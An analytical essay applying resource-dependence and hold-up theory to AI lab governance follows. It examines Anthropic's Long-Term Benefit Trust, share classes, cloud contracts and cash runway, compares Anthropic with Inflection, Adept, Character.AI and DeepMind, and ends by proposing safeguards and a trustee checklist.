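The support for prediction 6 is weak because, as noted earlier, a growing lab needs more suppliers anyway. The timing of the Amazon contract is the best evidence that OpenAI also wanted to rely less on Microsoft, but OpenAI signed that contract just after promising Microsoft another $250 billion.

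Prediction 4 passes its test, but the test was too narrow. Microsoft's dependence gave it a reason to keep OpenAI running and also a reason to overturn the board's decision, because losing the people behind its products to a competitor would have hurt it badly. As Microsoft's own models improve, it should care less about who runs OpenAI and lose less by withholding chips. It could also offer OpenAI's staff a working lab with its own large models, whereas in 2023 it had only a newly formed subsidiary.

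## Testing the predictions on Anthropic and on labs that were absorbed

In November 2023 OpenAI had one large cloud supplier, Microsoft, which was also ready to hire its staff. Anthropic now has more alternatives than OpenAI had then, because it buys compute from several large suppliers and has plenty of cash. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, three start-ups that built their own models, had fewer alternatives, and each lost its leaders to a hyperscaler in 2024. DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, got all its money from its owner. If the predictions are right, Anthropic's board should have the most freedom and DeepMind's leaders the least.

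### Who decides what at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
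| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of Anthropic's votes, far more than their share of the company, and new stock cannot dilute that percentage. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in all, of which the founders own about a tenth. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' voting share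 lapses once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. These terms would slow down a hostile bidder.

The trustees can't order anyone to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

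Anthropic's partners own much of the company but don't vote on these matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon is therefore above the 12% cap that it can waive, unless the cap counts shares differently. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering.

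Two of those purchases reduced the partners' leverage. Google paid about $10 billion, which was deducted from the $20 billion that Anthropic could request subject to conditions. The chip company AMD paid $2.5 billion that it would otherwise have released as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion regardless of its revenue. It kept about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale combined. With the cash and short-term investments it held in September, that comes to about $249 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since then.

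### How the trust can lose a vote or its powers

The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, but for much of the year it did not fill all four seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty in early October. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. Directors don't necessarily vote with whoever appointed them, and nothing suggests that a partner kept the seat empty. But trustees who expected a serious conflict would presumably have filled it sooner.

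Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among those who left. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who are not specialists in AI safety will depend more on executives to tell them whether an AI model is dangerous. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people with formal authority lose real authority when they depend on others for information in this way.

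Other people can also change the trust itself. Its designers described three ways to do so in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance:

- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, with the required majority growing over time.

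The shareholders' power is the kill switch that Fried and Reiter described. It did not appear in the company's charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its special stock. The author loops infers that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had already noted that without the exact thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the trust could act against shareholders' wishes.

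The share offering changed who could use such a power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' majority before the offering. Public investors now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form a large majority without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, a partner that wanted to get rid of the trust would have to win over both groups.

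That protects the trustees against Amazon and Google better than the old arrangement might have, but it gives employees a formal role that OpenAI's staff never had. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse a decision. Anthropic's employees could do that too, or join the founders in a vote against the trust. Many own shares, so if the trustees sought a long and expensive delay, it would cost those employees money.

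There is no public evidence that the trust has prevailed over a partner's interest, or that a partner has tried to overrule the trust. The trust's known decisions are appointments, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent don't show that suppliers have used them to press Anthropic. The trustees might have dropped proposals that a partner would have disliked, or no conflict might have arisen. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone.

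One of the trust's lesser-known rights could matter a great deal in such an event. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. The trustees would therefore know in advance if a partner were about to get its own copy of such a model, and could ask their directors to prevent it. Microsoft had broad rights to OpenAI's technology years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

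### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-known refusal was to a customer, the Department of Defense, which had a contract with it for up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these exceptions. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

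Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. If Hegseth had been able to enforce that statement in full, each would have had to give up either its defense contracts or Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its compute within weeks. The government had tried to use the partners against the lab, though no partner had made a threat itself.

The formal designation in early March was narrower, and all three companies kept working with Anthropic. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department. Google likewise said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon told its cloud customers the same and offered to help those with defense work move to other models. Microsoft went furthest, filing a brief supporting Anthropic's request that a court suspend the designation.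 A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation.

Anthropic faced some pressure in the other direction. Reuters reported in early March that investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The report doesn't establish that Jassy asked for a concession, and Anthropic kept both exceptions.

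This supports prediction 4, that a partner's dependence on a lab restrains the partner. The three companies sold Claude to their customers, and Amazon and Google owned large stakes in Anthropic, so abandoning it would have cost them a great deal. The episode is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's board can defy a partner, because the partners had little reason to object. They lost almost nothing when Anthropic turned down a contract worth about 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. They could also sell the Pentagon other models, and in May all three were among the companies that agreed to supply AI for its classified networks.

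### A supplier that reserved the right to judge

When SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. Published accounts of the agreement do not mention such a clause. They describe the 90-day exit right, which either side can use without giving a reason.

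That right makes Musk's condition almost unnecessary, because from early 2027 SpaceX could withdraw if it disapproved of a model, wanted the chips for its own models or found a higher-paying customer. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) notes that the supplier's AI division competes directly with Anthropic and estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The monthly bill has since grown about two and a half times. If the cost of moving grew in proportion, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion, which Anthropic could easily pay, though it would have more difficulty finding the machines.

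A condition about harm could undermine a safety decision or support one. If Anthropic's board released a model that some of its own researchers thought dangerous, SpaceX could threaten to withdraw, which would serve the trust's purpose. But Musk could also call a model harmful because he disliked its politics, and no neutral party would decide who was right. There is no sign that SpaceX has acted on the condition, and Anthropic has since bought more capacity from it. SpaceX would probably hesitate to withdraw because it earns so much from the contract.

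### The delay of November 2026

In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its most advanced work, or "pace the frontier", unless the rest of the industry did too. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

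Anthropic had therefore postponed a training run on its own while competitors kept working, despite its heavy take-or-pay commitments. It could afford the delay, since six weeks' worth of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 is about $8.2 billion, or 3% of its cash after the offering. The actual cost is lower because Anthropic can use the machines for other work in the meantime.

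The delay also had little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Delaying one run holds up progress much less than stopping research would, because the company can keep improving its methods and apply them when the run begins.

The training delay also cost Anthropic's partners little, because Google and Amazon receive their minimum payments whether or not a training run starts in December. It therefore fits prediction 5, that a board keeps its powers over matters that cost a partner little. The pause on releases could become more expensive for them, because they also earn fees on Claude's sales and customers may switch to a competitor's newer model. If the pause lasts many months and the partners still supply Anthropic on the same terms,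 that will be much better evidence of the lab's independence than the training delay.

Amodei announced both decisions as chief executive. He is also a director and one of the founders who control the general vote, and no published account suggests that the trust or its directors forced the delay on him. The delay shows that Anthropic's leadership can slow down when it wants to. Whether the trust could make the leadership slow down has not yet been tested.

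Both refusals came soon after Anthropic raised a lot of money. It turned down the Pentagon in the same month as its $30 billion funding round, and announced the delay ten days after its share offering closed. Prediction 2 implies this pattern, since a company that has just raised money has less to fear from investors. But Anthropic did not choose the timing of the Pentagon's deadline, and it has raised money so often that many decisions would fall near a funding round by chance.

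### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

In 2024, three hyperscalers each hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. The payment figures below come mostly from press reports.

| Lab | Partner | Payment | Who left | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of about 70 staff | A company selling AI to businesses |
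| Adept | Amazon, June | Not announced | The chief executive, other founders and about two thirds of the staff | A small team building software agents |
| Character.AI | Google, August | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | A chatbot service that relies largely on models built elsewhere |

Inflection is the most useful of the three for a trustee, because it was a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. It had raised about $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft, to build a chatbot called Pi. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. Most of Microsoft's payment was for a license to Inflection's models, and a smaller part reportedly settled any legal claims over the hiring. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run Inflection, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business.

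Inflection's legal form did not change, so its directors still had to balance profit against a public purpose, but the people and the ambition to build leading models were gone. Only shareholders can sue to enforce such a purpose, and Inflection's investors had little reason to sue because they reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of the team counted as a merger, and then allowed it. The regulator assessed whether the deal harmed competition, not whether anyone still served Inflection's mission.

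When Adept's leaders left, the company said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. It had raised about $415 million, far too little to keep up with OpenAI. In hold-up terms, its outside option was poor because its existing investors would have had to fund a much larger bet than the one they had made. Its leaders could get more computing power immediately by joining Amazon.

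Character.AI seems to have had better alternatives than Inflection. It had millions of users and had reportedly talked to Meta and Musk's xAI about a partnership. Google, which already supplied its computing, paid its investors at a $2.5 billion valuation, two and a half times its valuation in the 2023 funding round. Microsoft paid much less for Inflection than its $4 billion valuation from a year earlier. The difference fits the idea that better alternatives bring better terms, but Google also badly wanted to rehire Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

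None of these cases includes a known fight between a board and a partner. The founders wanted to leave and the boards agreed. The cases instead show a failure in which a governance structure stays in place while the people and technology it was meant to govern move elsewhere. A partner can bring this about without any votes if it has a license to the technology, enough money and leaders who are willing to join it.

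Anthropic's size protects it from the same fate to some extent. Microsoft paid about $9 million for each of Inflection's employees, and in 2023 it expected to pay about $32 million for each of OpenAI's. Anthropic is much larger than either company was, and at the offer price the founders' Class A shares alone were worth about $139 billion. But the stock-market listing makes it easier for staff to leave. OpenAI's employees had to worry in 2023 that their shares would become worthless if they quit together. Employees of a listed company can generally keep their vested shares and sell them after they leave, once any restrictions on selling end. A partner that hired them would have to replace only their unvested shares.

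### DeepMind and full ownership

Before he founded Inflection, Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, another mission-minded lab, which lost its independence when Google bought it for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders asked Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military uses.

For years afterwards, DeepMind's leaders tried to win legal independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff that spring. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its own research group, Google Brain, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

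DeepMind had very little to bargain with. It earned its revenue from other companies in Google's group, and in 2019 its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt. Google already owned the models, the machines and the residual control rights, so it would have gained nothing by giving them up. Casciaro and Piskorski argue similarly, in their work on mergers, that the stronger side rarely agrees to change an arrangement that suits it. The researchers could have threatened to resign together, the one threat that worked at OpenAI, but there is no sign that they did. They would have had to leave their models behind, and in 2021 few other companies could have offered them comparable computing power.

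The lab still had some authority. In July 2021, a few months after the talks ended, DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a free database of its results. Google gave up little by this and gained a good deal of prestige. Prediction 5 implies this combination of freedom over science and no freedom over ownership. DeepMind's founders also stayed in charge of the research, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, now runs the merged lab. Under full ownership they could no longer refuse Google anything important, but they could still influence it from inside.

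### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Anthropic | Absorbed labs and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share and replacement time | Weak support: it has several suppliers and has refused a customer and delayed a model | Weak support: DeepMind, with one source of everything, could not win independence |
| 2. Renewals, funding and consents | Mixed: it refused things soon after raising money, but the trust kept its seats through the offering | Supported: Adept gave up its original plan when it would have needed more money |
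| 3. Staff, technology and customers | Untested | Supported: three labs lost their purpose once a partner took their people |
| 4. The partner's own dependence | Supported: three clouds stood by it against the Pentagon | Weak support: Google had little need to accept DeepMind's terms |
| 5. Matters cheap to the partner | Supported: the training delay cost partners little | Supported: DeepMind could give AlphaFold away |
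| 6. Diversifying or integrating | Supported: it added suppliers | Supported: the start-ups' teams joined hyperscalers |

The labs fall roughly in the order the theories predict. Anthropic has refused more than the others, and DeepMind failed to get what it needed to refuse its owner. But besides its number of suppliers, Anthropic differs from the other labs in having far more revenue, founders with a majority of the general vote, and a leadership that says it wants to slow down. Any of these could explain its refusals. A company with the same suppliers but a chief executive who wanted faster releases might never have refused anything.

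The support for prediction 3 looks stronger than it is, because these three start-ups are famous for losing their teams. A fair test would also include start-ups that hyperscalers tried and failed to absorb, but most such approaches never become public. Almost anything a dependent lab does will confirm prediction 6, because it counts both finding new suppliers and joining a partner as successes. Casciaro and Piskorski's finding that mutual dependence encourages mergers doesn't help much here, since Inflection and Adept needed the hyperscalers far more than the hyperscalers needed them.

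The comparison also lacks the case that would matter most to a trustee, an open disagreement among the founders, directors and partners about a major safety decision. Anthropic's trust has had the right to choose a majority of the board only since February 2026, and no such disagreement has occurred in that time. If the trustees wanted to stop a training run for a year and Amodei and Google both wanted to continue, the trustees could replace four directors, and the new board could dismiss Amodei. But the founders could ask the staff to help them overrule the trust, and nobody outside the company knows which side would win.

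## Choosing safeguards and estimating how long a lab could refuse

Only a few companies can supply a leading lab with enough chips, so its board can't eliminate the lab's dependence on them. But it can influence which companies the lab depends on and on what terms. Writers on resource dependence and on hold-up have proposed several ways to do this.

### What Pfeffer, Salancik and Williamson proposed

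Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory: Past and Future*, rank Pfeffer and Salancik's tactics by how much each constrains a company. Finding other suppliers and growing larger constrain it least, followed by trade associations, alliances and joint ventures, then a board seat for the partner, and finally a merger. They advise choosing the least constraining tactic that reduces the dependence. Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory: A Review*, also list political action and changes of executives.

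Giving a cloud partner a board seat is a poor safeguard for a lab. Davis and Cobb describe this arrangement as "trading sovereignty for support", and by the 1990s large American companies rarely shared directors with their main suppliers. US law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914, and several cloud partners now compete with the labs they supply.

Drees and Heugens measured how strongly each tactic is linked to autonomy, a company's freedom to decide how to use its own resources. Alliances and shared directors had the strongest links, and producing a resource in-house had a weak one. Joint ventures and mergers had no link once the researchers allowed for factors such as a company's size and age. Drees and Heugens think this is because leaving an alliance is much easier than undoing a merger. Even the strongest links were small, and companies that were already independent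 may have found it easier to form alliances. Still, the results give a lab some reason to prefer several contracts it can leave to a joint company with one partner.

Political help can be powerful, as when the attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control, but a government can also be the source of the pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, ruling that the government's measures were retaliation. A divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

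Williamson's remedies were long contracts, integration and what he called hostages. Integration puts the lab and its supplier under one owner, so it preserves the board's independence only if the lab itself buys or builds the data centers.

A long contract works better if it includes a procedure for unforeseen events. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal contract with the Nevada Power Company that treats a price more than 10% above or below the market price as a hardship. The two sides then have 60 days to agree on a remedy, and if they can't, an arbitrator decides. A lab could ask for a similar clause that lets it postpone payments during a safety delay, with an arbitrator to judge whether the reason is genuine. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $17 billion every six months. Postponing that sum by six months would cost the three clouds roughly $0.5 billion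 in interest at 6%, a small cost to them if the lab offered something in return.

### Hostages

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) uses "hostage" to mean something a company will lose if it abandons a deal. Suppose a supplier spends 10 on equipment for one customer and will spend another 30 if the customer takes delivery. When the customer orders, it doesn't know what the product will be worth, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

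If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 50 to break even. At that price the customer cancels half the time, so each completed order has to earn 20 above the running cost. If the customer instead puts up a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the price falls to 40. The customer now takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 30 to it, because canceling would cost it 10. Its average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

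A take-or-pay minimum has much the same effect. Anthropic gives up the freedom to cancel in exchange for cheaper compute than it could rent at short notice. This makes commercial sense but also discourages stopping. In the example, the customer takes delivery 70% of the time instead of 50%. A lab with similar terms would sometimes keep using machines when it would otherwise have stopped. The calculation doesn't include any harm the lab's models might do to other people.

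Williamson warned that whoever holds a hostage, meaning something valuable posted as security, may want to keep it. A supplier holding one could follow the letter of a contract but be so unhelpful that the customer cancels and forfeits it. He therefore advised a king who loves two daughters equally, and must hand one over, to send the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to keep her. A good hostage is valuable to its owner and worth little to anyone else, so cash is a poor choice.

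The lab and its cloud partner can avoid giving each other assets as hostages if both make investments specific to the relationship. For example, the partner could build a data center for the lab, and the lab could write software for the partner's chips. Each keeps its own assets if they separate, so neither can seize the other's by provoking a breakup.

According to a critical online summary of Williamson's paper, a hostage deters a company only if the other side would actually carry out its threat. Mutual investments largely avoid this problem because they lose value when the relationship ends, without anyone having to carry out a threat.

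### Nine safeguards

**A second supplier already in use** addresses the risk in prediction 1, that a board's powers weaken when one partner supplies most of a lab's compute and is slow to replace. The second supplier should run some important work, since a signed contract doesn't prove that the lab's software will run well on other chips. The lab pays for portable software and often for spare capacity. The safeguard fails if the supplier has no spare machines in a shortage, or if it leaves. PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's compute independence from 5.0 to 8.0 in 2026 after SpaceX confirmed its contract with Anthropic. The increase seems generous, since SpaceX is a competitor and can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

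**Staggering contract end dates** addresses prediction 2, that powers fail mainly at renewals, funding rounds and requests for consent. If only one contract expires at a time, the lab can keep running on the others while it negotiates. The drawback is that it must negotiate more often, with less business to offer each time. Anthropic's dates are only partly staggered. According to Sean, its minimum commitments to Microsoft and Google, which make up 60% of the total for the three clouds, end in June and July 2033. Its minimum commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036. Staggering also does little for a lab that needs more chips long before any of its contracts ends.

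**Owned data centers** also address prediction 1, and building them is one of the responses predicted for a dependent lab (prediction 6). They take years and a lot of capital to build. Anthropic has gone part of the way by leasing sites and chips. Cape Fear Advisors describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. A lab doesn't need a cloud company's permission to use its own site, but it still has to fill the site with chips and replace them several times in 20 years.

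Prediction 3, that powers fail fastest where a partner can absorb a lab's staff, technology and customers, calls for two safeguards. One is **limits on hiring**, which could require a partner to pay if it hired more than, say, a tenth of the lab's researchers within six months. Microsoft expected to spend $25 billion on absorbing OpenAI's staff, so a $10 billion penalty would have raised that cost by 40%. But staff could still go to another company, and an agreement not to hire can break competition law. Most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor are also unenforceable in California, where both labs are based. Limits on hiring also restrict employees who may have good reasons to leave, including concerns about safety.

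**Limits on technology licenses** are easier to enforce. A lab can exclude unreleased models from a license and keep the right to suspend it during an investigation, but the lab will probably receive less money for a narrower license. The limits come too late if the partner already has a copy of the model and knows how to run it.

**Non-voting stakes** address the risk in prediction 2, because an investor might otherwise demand votes when a lab needs money. Some investors will pay less for such shares, and the shares don't stop a partner from attaching conditions to its next payment.

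**Cash reserves** are another response to the same prediction. The drawback is that existing owners sell part of the company earlier than they otherwise would. A reserve doesn't help if the lab has already promised the money to suppliers or can't find chips to buy with it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. A board could ask for a second plan in which demand is strong but the lab chooses not to release anything for a year.

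**Access to contracts** helps trustees estimate p and L, the chance and cost of retaliation. It also gives them the renewal dates, which matter for prediction 2. Partners may insist on confidentiality, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The safeguard fails if trustees have no staff who can interpret the contracts.

**Public disclosure of terms** makes it harder for a partner to retaliate discreetly, which gives the partner more reason to protect its reputation by holding back. That supports prediction 4, that a partner holds back when it has a lot to lose. But disclosure also gives competitors useful information about prices, and it can weaken a lab by showing each partner what the others have obtained. Regulators could require access to the full contracts but publish only the termination rights, funding conditions and consent rights.

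### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Spread evenly, that is about $55 billion a year over five years or about $28 billion a year over ten. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share offering, nearly all of the $141 billion it had raised. If Anthropic had no revenue, that money would cover the minimums for about 28 months on the five-year schedule or 57 months on the ten-year schedule.

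Neither schedule is realistic. The contracts run for different periods, and by Sean's calculation their yearly averages add up to about $34 billion. Anthropic has also committed money to other suppliers and to chip leases. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total obligations before the end of 2030. Subtracting the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 leaves $380.9 billion for the following 39 months, or about $117 billion a year.

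| Payments counted | Yearly rate | Months covered by $131 billion | Months covered by $249 billion, after the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minimums over ten years | $28 billion | 57 | 108 |
| Three minimums over their actual terms | $34 billion | 46 | 88 |
| Three minimums over five years | $55 billion | 28 | 54 |
| All commitments at the first year's rate | $71 billion | 22 | 42 |
| All commitments as projected to 2030 | $71 billion, then $117 billion | 18 | 30 |

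These figures leave out wages and other running costs. Rijo's third-quarter figures help to estimate them. Revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $0.57 billion imply costs of $17.52 billion. Of that, $9.86 billion was for compute and infrastructure and $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching donations. The remaining $5.7 billion works out to about $23 billion a year. Some of it is probably shares given to staff, and some, such as fees to cloud providers, would fall if sales fell.

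### Pausing training, releases or sales

If a lab pauses training, its revenue doesn't fall at first, because customers keep using the existing models. If it pauses releases, revenue shrinks as customers move to competitors' newer models. If it withdraws its models from sale, revenue stops immediately. The table below adds $23 billion a year in other costs to the last row of the previous table. It assumes that revenue would otherwise stay at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, and that a long pause in releases would halve it.

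| What Anthropic pauses | Yearly revenue | Months covered by $131 billion | Months covered by $249 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $68 billion | 30 | 49 |
| Releases, with half of revenue lost | $34 billion | 20 | 33 |
| All sales | None | 15 | 25 |

After the offering, Anthropic could therefore, on paper, stop all sales for about two years and still pay what it has promised. The real period could be longer, because the projected payments probably include some that Anthropic could cancel, especially those to SpaceXAI. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion in undrawn credit, though banks often attach conditions that a company without sales could not meet.

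Competition would probably end such a pause before the money ran out. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic would begin to lose customers within months even if it paused only training, long before its cash ran low. Those customers have committed to little future spending. According to Kahn, about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come.

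Suppose instead that one partner, Google, retaliated by cutting off Anthropic's supply in breach of contract, and Anthropic lost a third of its revenue for the two years it took to find a replacement. Anthropic would lose about $45 billion in sales but would no longer owe Google about $33 billion in minimum payments. The net loss of $12 billion is about 5% of Anthropic's cash after the offering, not counting any extra cost for new machines. If Google kept to the contract but refused to supply more than it required, Anthropic would still owe the $33 billion. In either case, Anthropic would find it harder to replace the chips than to cover the loss.

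An assessor should compare the number of months a lab's cash would last with the time it needs to replace its largest supplier. If the cash would last 15 months and a replacement takes 24, the lab would run out of money before it could switch, so the partner only has to wait. With 33 months of cash, the board would have time to find another supplier, if one has capacity. OpenAI's cash would probably last a much shorter time than Anthropic's, but outsiders can't calculate how long until the company publishes its cash and the terms of its contracts.

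### Where the dependence goes

Drees and Heugens note that attempts to restore autonomy rarely succeed completely and tend to create new dependence. Anthropic's leased chips are an example. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lease reduces Anthropic's need for Google's cloud, but Anthropic still relies on chips that Google designs, and it now also relies on Broadcom's guarantee and lenders who expect regular payments.

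Anthropic's cash reserve has made it less dependent on its partners but more dependent on public shareholders. These shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. A board that expects to need another large share sale within a year therefore has less freedom than its current cash suggests.

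Protecting Anthropic against its partners' votes also gave its founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Giving the founders this power may be a good exchange if they care more about safety than Amazon and Google do, but it would be a bad one if the trustees had to restrain the founders themselves.

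Customers can gain leverage over a lab too. Anthropic's multi-year contracts with businesses would help pay for a pause in training. But if the contracts promise access to particular models, withdrawing a dangerous model could mean breaking hundreds of contracts at once.

A board should therefore ask who gains power from each safeguard, and whether that group would resist the decisions the board is most likely to need. A lender who only wants regular payments may resist those decisions less than a cloud partner who profits from every release.

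### When several partners want the same thing

Suppose a lab has three cloud partners, and its loss would be 10 if one left, 35 if two left, and 80 if all three left. The losses rise steeply because the lab would drop its least important work first. Each partner has a 20% chance of retaliating against a delay by leaving. If the three decide independently, the expected loss is about 8. If they all react the same way, there is a 20% chance that all three leave, and the expected loss is 16, the same as with a single partner.

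A long pause in releases would hurt Amazon, Google and Microsoft alike, so they wouldn't need to coordinate their response. Competition law would also forbid some forms of coordination. All three responded in much the same way to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which suggests they may also respond alike when their interests conflict with Anthropic's.

A lab is more independent when its partners earn money in different ways. A landlord who collects the same rent whether or not a model ships has little reason to oppose a delay. The same is true of a cloud company that owns no shares in the lab, sells none of its models and could easily rent the machines to someone else. However, such a company also has less reason to help the lab in a crisis. A board could keep one large supplier of this kind.

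### A checklist for a trustee or regulator

A trustee can ask the lab's executives for these answers, and a regulator may have the power to demand them.

| Step | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence | Which partner would take longest to replace? | The same company is also the largest source of money or customers |
| 2. Cost of moving | What would it cost to move the lab's main work? | Nobody has run that work on another supplier's chips in the past year |
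| 3. Contracts | What can each partner still decide for itself? | Trustees have seen only summaries, or several contracts end within a few months of each other |
| 4. Staff and technology | Could a partner rebuild the lab? | It has a license to unreleased models and is trying to hire senior researchers |
| 5. Cash | How long could the lab pay its bills without new releases, and without sales? | The cash would run out before the lab could replace its largest supplier |
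| 6. Past decisions | Which delays did directors consider and drop? | Executives agree on release dates with a partner before the board discusses them |
| 7. Safeguards | Who gained power from the latest safeguard? | One group can waive it alone, or every partner would lose from the same decision |
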